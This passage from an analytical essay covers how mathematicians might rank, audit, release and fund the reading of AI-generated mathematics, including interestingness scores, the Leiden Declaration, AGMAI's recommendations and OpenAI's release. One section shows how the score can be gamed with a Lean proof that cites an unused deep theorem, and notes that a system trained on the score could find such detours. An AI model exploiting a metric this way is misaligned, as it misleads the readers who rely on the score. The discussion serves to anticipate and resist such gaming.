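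The ranking is most useful to someone who wants a few good lemmas and doesn't mind missing the rest. Under the same assumptions, the top 1,000 would include about 130 good ones, compared with 10 in a random 1,000. Finding 900 of the 1,000 good lemmas would take about 52,000 readings, so the ranking is least useful to someone who needs to find most of them.

The example probably overstates the savings on real machine output. Gangloff measured his AUROCs on theorems that people chose to write and reviewers accepted into Mathlib, not on raw lemmas from a program. If much of the output consisted of close variants, the score would put many versions of the same good theorem near the top.

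### Asking people directly

Researchers can ask mathematicians what they value instead of inferring it from what they do. Gangloff describes two such studies. In one, *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared how interesting people and language models find mathematical problems, and found that the models did not reliably match people. Gangloff's own result looks better for language models, but his judge had the much easier task of separating a few prominent theorems from a mass of technical lemmas. Judging a problem's interest is harder because it can depend on whether the problem is fun or instructive to solve.

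Quaresma and Graziani (2026) surveyed experts on what makes geometry theorems interesting and reported six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Only some of these have counterparts among Gangloff's features. The length of a statement gives some indication of simplicity, and the chain of results it depends on gives some indication of depth, but no feature measures aesthetic value or historical relevance.

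Surprise is harder to interpret. Gangloff measures how improbable the text of a statement is to a language model, and theorems whose statements are improbable to a general model score lower. But a mathematician may be surprised that a plainly worded fact is true, which is a different kind of surprise. Usefulness is also hard to interpret. The experts name it as a reason for interest, but later use adds almost nothing to Gangloff's predictions for theorems. Perhaps the experts mean useful ideas, while a count of later proofs mostly reflects which lemmas are convenient.

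Gangloff prefers the traces to surveys because the traces record many decisions that mathematicians actually made, rather than answers to a researcher's question. But surveys can reveal the reasons for a decision, which the traces don't. He suggests combining the two by showing experts matched pairs of theorems and asking which is more interesting. Pairs of close variants would be especially informative because both his features and his judge fail on them.

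### Objections to sorting by machine

A score fitted to past choices may entrench fashion. If mathematicians neglected an area or a style of theorem, the program will rank it low, people will go on neglecting it, and the next program will be fitted to those choices. Gangloff replies that trends are part of what he wants to measure, because a community that values an area really does find its results more interesting. He also shows that weights fitted to papers from 2010 to 2018 work as well on papers from 2025 and 2026 as weights fitted to the newer papers. The weights are therefore stable, but an entrenched fashion would be stable too, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

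A partial remedy is to read some results at random. In the example above, 1,000 randomly chosen lemmas would contain about ten good ones, and readers could check whether the score had ranked those low. This takes a lot of reading for ten lemmas, but without it nobody would learn which good lemmas the filter misses.

Another objection is that the labels measure prominence rather than worth. Gangloff concedes that people cite and name results by famous mathematicians more often, that textbooks include theorems because they are easy to teach, and that a good lemma in a little-read paper may go unnoticed. He answers that these distortions affect different labels, so no single one is likely to explain a pattern found in all three labels. The features also contain no information about who proved a theorem or when.

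This is a good defence against accidents of fame, but all three groups belong to the same mathematical culture and might overrate deep, difficult theorems. The Metamath results suggest that such a bias would undervalue basic theorems that mathematicians need. Mathematicians use the commutative law constantly, yet Mathlib's weights rank the group of laws it belongs to below ordinary lemmas. The score is therefore a reasonable way to predict which theorems mathematicians will treat as main results, but a low score is weak evidence that nobody needs a theorem.

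People may also start producing statements designed to score well, much as Mathlib's contributors favoured the maintenance work that somebody counted. Aksenov and colleagues say that the proof-to-statement ratio "can be gamed", and the statements about proofs of 0 = 1 show how. Gangloff's features are open to cruder tricks, because Lean's kernel doesn't require a proof to be short or relevant:

```
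theorem easy : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  have h := deep_theorem
  rfl
```

The second line cites a deep theorem and never uses it. A program that counts every cited result would still place `easy` at the top of a long chain of earlier results and give it a higher score. A tool can delete unused steps before scoring, but a proof that takes a long, unnecessary detour and uses every step is much harder to detect. A system trained to maximize the score could find such detours without anyone intending to cheat.

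Combining several features with a judge makes the score harder to game, since a trick that raises one feature may lower another or look silly to the judge. It also helps to compute the score from the shortest proof anyone can find, and to use the score only to decide what people read first, not what they publish or reward. Gangloff's tests don't cover deliberate gaming, because the people who wrote the theorems in his data didn't know anyone would score them. His accuracy figures therefore hold only for authors who aren't trying to raise their scores, so a company that trains its model on the same measure its readers use for triage can't rely on them.

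## Proposals for releasing, refereeing and reading machine-made mathematics

An interestingness score can help mathematicians choose what to read first, but someone still has to read it. In 2026, mathematicians proposed changes to how companies release results, what journals ask of authors and who pays the readers.

### Warnings from mathematicians

The earliest of these proposals grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Sixteen researchers spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which they published in June 2026. The Indian Express reports that the declaration soon had hundreds of signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* later put the number of signatories in the thousands.

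Validity is one of the drafters' main worries. Language models write plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which puts referees under growing pressure. A Lean certificate removes that worry for the results that have one, but it doesn't address the drafters' other concerns. Models return published ideas without citing their authors, companies announce results in blog posts that omit what a reader needs to evaluate them, and universities may begin to reward the use of AI for its own sake. The drafters also worry that the significance of results will suffer. As Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* explains, mathematicians look for questions that may lead to new techniques, whereas a company may prefer questions that show off its model.

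The drafters ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for correctness and credit human authors. They ask professional organizations to write guidelines for AI in publishing and refereeing, and to prepare to step in when someone claims a major result by unconventional means. The advice is voluntary, and following it would mostly require time from authors and organizations.

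The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, doubts that the recommendations can protect credit. Authors normally cite the results they use directly, not everything those results depend on. If machine proofs multiply faster than human ones, human work will end up further and further down the chain of dependencies, even if everybody cites correctly.

When OpenAI released its ten results in August, it expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effects, including the declaration's signatories, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. Its Navier–Stokes announcement in September set off a larger protest. Three days later, 27 Fields medallists, including Martin Hairer, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to companies using open problems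 to measure their models, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). If companies stopped using open problems in this way, fewer results would need readers, but those that already exist would still need them.

### The advisory group and its 600 replies

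OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred to set up an independent group and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine unpaid members, including Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. The group has no power over what any company decides. It can publish advice that OpenAI did not ask for, but El Comercio reports that it does not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress.

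Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, questioned the point of advising companies. If they had cared about academic standards, he wrote, they could easily have hired mathematicians. Hairer expected the laboratories to use the group for publicity, but thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor releases if they refused to explain how to do better. The group also has an advantage over hired advisers because it can criticize a release in public.

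On 21 September, OpenAI announced an advisory group, AGMAI, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and reported there that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It named only one of them, Navier–Stokes. The group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, but a plurality need not be a majority, and the respondents were self-selected.

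The group first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. According to The Indian Express, it worries about a two-tier system in which laboratories advance faster than everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own discipline. Its other recommendations are for laboratories that continue the testing anyway.

If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group wants it released in the usual way, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the group wants the laboratory to first improve the manuscript and disclose how the result was produced, then help pay for people to understand it. Existing nonprofit institutions should choose which of these efforts to support, because the group does not want laboratories to direct how mathematicians study their output.

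### What OpenAI did a week later

OpenAI said that it had drawn on this advice for its October release. The match is uneven.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Published the results of such tests |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released 722 manuscripts on 6 October |
| Search the literature and cite whoever introduced an idea | Promised better citations in future releases |
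| Rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no laboratory controls, with lasting identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Withheld the name and the prompts, summarized the reasoning for 10 of 372 groups and gave an average for the computation |
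| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty its model failed to solve | Gave the approximate number attempted, 4,000, without a list of failures |
| Support human understanding through existing nonprofit institutions | Committed $5 million to a Simons Foundation programme on 15 October |

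Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI omitted the prompts and the compute figures for individual problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it did not name the model. The prompts matter because OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model to repeat the results.

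OpenAI did best on speed and on figures for the release as a whole. It did worse on the work each manuscript needed separately, which would have saved readers the most time. A week is a short time to improve 722 manuscripts, but AGMAI thinks language models make substantial improvements easy and does not want laboratories to leave that work to mathematicians.

Several of these recommendations would help with digestion, especially those on exposition and citations. AGMAI also suggests machine-readable metadata linking each theorem in a manuscript to its formal counterpart, which would help with statement audits. OpenAI's Lean proof for the Calderón problem established a different theorem from the manuscript's main claim, and such a link could have made this obvious. The norms for the initial release do not call for a laboratory to rank its results by significance, so readers would still have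 to do the triage.

Engadget described the results as "confirmed by" the advisory group, a role the group had not claimed, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed the results. The second account fits the group's stated purpose of advising on releases. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process and said people would need time to understand the work.

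### Whether to release everything at once

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a US-based organization with a reported 752 members, rejected the release the next day. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing. AHM (2026) argues that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring its central premise, that companies should not run these tests at all. It also denies that the release advances mathematics, and objects that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

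AHM is right that OpenAI went against the group's first request. The claim that nobody asked is more doubtful, because mathematicians had published many of the problems as open questions. Lehalle defends it best in a footnote, arguing that mathematicians singled out problems like Navier–Stokes because they expected to learn a great deal on the way to a solution, so an answer that teaches them nothing is not what they wanted.

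OpenAI gives two reasons for its work. It expanded the tests because its model had outgrown the existing ones, Free Press Journal reports, and it expects mathematical discoveries to have wide applications. The first reason explains why the company runs the tests, but not why it needs to use open research problems as tests, the practice the Fields medallists object to.

There is a strong case for releasing results once they exist, and AGMAI makes prompt release its first principle. Between 21 September and 6 October, people working on long-standing problems knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 but not whether theirs was among them. A student choosing a thesis topic could not rely on a problem being open, or read the solution if it had been solved. Publishing a list of the solved problems with the best available proofs would end this uncertainty, even if OpenAI needed months to improve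 the prose.

AHM's pledge does not forbid members from reading machine-made results, though a paid audit for a laboratory would presumably break it. A boycott would therefore leave fewer people to do this work without directly reducing the number of manuscripts. It could still pressure a company that wants mathematicians to vouch for its results.

### Disclosure lists and named auditors

Kallel and El Louadi, who measured the Lean files of OpenAI's August release, want every laboratory to report at least the following:

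- how many problems it attempted and how many it abandoned;
- how it selected them;
- what it spent on computation, including failures;
- how many hours people spent on formalization and on reviewing the statements;
- who reviewed the statements, and with what qualifications;
- which definitions the developers wrote themselves instead of taking them from a reviewed library.

The laboratory would do this work, and it would take little effort. Kallel and El Louadi think OpenAI already tracked most of these items in August, and a program can extract the list of local definitions. Like them, AGMAI asks for failures and the selection procedure, but it also asks for prompts and reasoning, whereas they ask for the reviewers and their hours.

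The number of attempts matters for planning as well as for judging the model. OpenAI's 4,000 problems led to about 300 certified results. Suppose each result needs a 20-hour statement audit. If the company announced a run on 40,000 similar problems, mathematicians could expect about 3,000 certified results and 60,000 hours of audits, more than 30 years of full-time work for one person. They could not estimate this before the results arrived without knowing how many problems were attempted in the first run.

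Kallel and El Louadi also want the statement audit to be a separate job from refereeing. They want institutions to credit auditors by name and, where possible, pay them. They think journals that accept formalized results should require an audit and record who did it.

Some people already do similar work. Thomas Bloom reviewed the formal statements for FrontierMath Erdős, and Tejpal Virk's MathVet project reviews statements from the October release. A standard file, `formalization.yaml`, records who checked what, and AGMAI asks laboratories to include it. But Kallel and El Louadi don't name any journal that requires an audit or any institution that pays for one.

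They also suggest labelling each claim with one of four levels of assurance:

1. The kernel has accepted the proof.
2. The developers have also separated the statements from the proofs so that others can audit them.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Somebody has also argued in print that the formal statement matches the informal question.

They put the August release at level 2. Bloom's benchmark seems to reach level 3. Cârstea and Oksanen's special case of the Calderón problem seems to reach level 4, since they published both the formal statement and an explanation of it.

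The scale works less well for results without a formal proof. Kallel and El Louadi say that the unit-distance counterexample in effect reached level 4 in May, when mathematicians published a version rewritten for human readers, but no kernel had yet checked the whole argument. The about 420 October manuscripts without a Lean proof have no level, no matter how carefully referees have checked them. Separate marks for validity and fidelity would cover these cases. Neither the scale nor separate marks would help with triage, because "T and 7 = 7" could get the top rating under either system.

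### What journals could ask for

Between March and 20 August 2026, the share of mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv that disclosed a substantive contribution from AI rose from 1.4 to 14.1 percent, according to a study by Jin, Ke and Sui cited in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026). Part of the rise may reflect more disclosure rather than more use, since the Leiden drafters began urging authors to disclose AI use during this period. But the figures also omit authors who used AI without disclosing it.

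The most drastic response among journals is that of *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, which, Lehalle reports, stopped evaluating new manuscripts. This spares referees but shuts out authors who wrote every line themselves. AGMAI's two routes would reduce the load more selectively. Only a result that some mathematician understands would go to a journal, and the rest would go to a repository where readers can comment. Each journal submission would then have at least one person able to answer a referee's questions. The rule depends on authors' honesty, though, because an editor cannot easily tell whether an author understands a manuscript.

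Lehalle wants journals to start asking authors to declare their choice of problem and angle, and their chain of reasoning. In his view, machines can supply the remaining part of a paper, the arguments for each link in that chain. He calls the angle the paper's "intension". The Pythagorean theorem, for example, can be proved by cutting up areas or by comparing similar triangles, and each proof connects the theorem to a different part of geometry.

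Lehalle defines this angle by the proof's intermediate statements and their vocabulary. Reordering independent steps doesn't change the angle, but removing the lemmas can destroy it. If a program expands every lemma until only elementary steps remain, two proofs that used different ideas may become identical, so the expanded version no longer shows which idea the author had.

He asks authors to show which assumptions each lemma in the chain of reasoning uses. Suppose a proof has three steps. The first needs assumption A, the second needs a restrictive assumption B, and the third needs neither. If the author publishes each step as a separate lemma, readers can see that they should try to improve the second and that they can reuse the other two where B fails. If the author combines the first two steps in one lemma, that lemma requires both A and B, and readers can no longer tell that the first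 step works without B.

Editors would ask authors to identify such weak and strong links, and referees would check that nobody can easily improve the weak ones. Lehalle proposes this because a machine can produce a valid proof made entirely of weak links, and a reader who sees only the certificate would not know. His proposal addresses digestion and significance, and authors would do most of the work. He describes no journal that has adopted it, and his paper is a work in progress.

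A laboratory could have a model write these declarations too. A program can check which assumptions a lemma uses, so that part would be hard to fake. But a lemma's usefulness elsewhere is a matter of judgement, and a model could exaggerate it in a claim that a referee would need hours to assess.

### Software for deciding together

Enric Cosme Llópez of the University of Valencia and his student encountered the reading problem in their own work. The student had formalized a theory of higher-order categories in Lean for his bachelor's thesis. Agents later formalized the whole thesis and part of one of Cosme Llópez's papers in a couple of nights. In November, neither Cosme Llópez nor his student had audited the new formalizations in detail. They concluded that their group needed better ways to organize its work more than further proofs.

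They propose a shared environment that each research group would run on its own computers. People and agents would discuss mathematics in the same threads, and every message, document and theorem would have an author, a history and a permanent address. Private conversations would stay private until someone moved them into the group's shared record. An agent's contribution would also carry the name of the person it worked for, as in "Claude, for Ada". Before spending an afternoon on a statement, a member could find out who had checked it.

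In an example the two wrote themselves, Ada sketches a proof that every group with p² elements is commutative when p is prime. Claude objects that one step needs its own proof, while Codex replies that both steps are already in Mathlib. A colleague, Bob, reads both answers and decides that the step deserves a separate lemma in their notes. The disagreement stays on record for anyone who later wonders why the lemma is there. The theorem itself is also in Mathlib, but neither agent mentions this, which shows why the environment would need a good search across libraries too.

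They want groups to connect their libraries so that a program can search all of them, detect when two groups have formalized the same result with different definitions, and link the versions. This could save people from auditing the same theorem twice.

The proposal would make it easier to divide the work of auditing and digesting results, but it has no method for ranking them. It helps a group decide what deserves attention mainly by making the discussion visible to everyone. Cosme Llópez and his student leave open which results people should review themselves and which they can delegate to agents. Their prototype, Stemma, avoids the question by requiring a person to approve every result, which they acknowledge creates a bottleneck.

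Groups would use their own machines and subscriptions, though larger institutions could provide a server. The first version of Stemma, released on 16 October, is still unstable, and its makers don't mention any use by other groups. It also lacks the network of libraries and the tool for moving private discussions into the shared record.

### The $15 million for workshops

Digestion is the task that has attracted substantial funding. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a longstanding supporter of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the foundation will manage the money and invite proposals for workshops and other activities. Participants will evaluate recent results, learn to use AI tools and discuss standards for them.

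Both companies confirmed their shares in posts on X. OpenAI is contributing $5 million to help mathematicians understand results produced by AI, including its own recent ones. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude as well as money. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that the $15 million is a joint commitment of all three organizations, so the remaining $5 million presumably comes from the foundation.

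The arrangement follows AGMAI's advice that an existing nonprofit should distribute the money. OpenAI's share also looks reasonable compared with what it spent on the results. At the rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 of computation per result, attempting 4,000 problems would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, excluding the cost of training the model, if failures cost as much as successes.

Workshops are better suited to results that a group of specialists already wants to understand than to a statement that needs one expert for 20 hours. At $100 an hour, auditing all 300 or so certified results from October would cost about $600,000, or 4 percent of the programme's announced value. Somebody could apply for such a project under the open call, but neither company mentioned statement audits in its announcement. Some of the money will go towards teaching mathematicians to use AI tools, which could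 increase the number of results that need readers.

### More readers or the same readers

Kallel and El Louadi treat the expert hours available for audits as fixed for years, because the people who could do the audits would otherwise be proving theorems. If so, paying for audits and digestion would only take them away from their own research. But even if the number of experts is fixed, the time they spend on this work can change.

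Suppose a subfield has 50 experts who each spend four hours a month on statement audits. If an audit takes 20 hours, they complete 10 a month. If paying them raises this to 16 hours each, the same experts complete 40. But if machines produce 300 certified claims a month, 260 still go unaudited.

How much mathematics loses depends on what the experts give up. If they would have spent the additional 12 hours proving lemmas that a machine can now prove, the loss is small. If the hours come from supervising students or refereeing papers by human authors, the backlog moves to those tasks. Cutting supervision does the most harm, because supervision trains the next generation of readers.

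Rewarding people for digesting machine proofs is more likely to increase the supply of human attention than rewarding them for audits. A student who rewrites a machine proof for other people learns its technique and can then read similar proofs faster, while an auditor who studies only the statement learns less. Workshops can also bring in people from neighbouring fields, just as number theorists helped discrete geometry by explaining the unit-distance counterexample. All this takes time, and Kallel and El Louadi expect that more mathematicians will become fluent in formal languages only over decades.

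Students will also hesitate if the work does not lead to jobs. Bessis argues that mathematicians earn credit mainly by being the first to prove theorems, and a workshop grant does not change what hiring committees count. Departments could accept a thesis that explains an important machine proof, and journals could publish such explanations as papers. That would cost much less than $15 million, but committees would have to agree that explaining someone else's theorem can be as good as proving one's own.

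Who pays also affects how much there is to read. AGMAI proposes that a laboratory's support grow with the importance and complexity of what it releases, but sets no rate. If a laboratory had to pay for a 20-hour audit of every certified result at $100 an hour, each audit would cost $2,000, at least twice the estimated cost of the computation. The laboratory would then have a reason to publish only its best results. It might also keep the others secret, leaving mathematicians to work on problems the laboratory had already solved.
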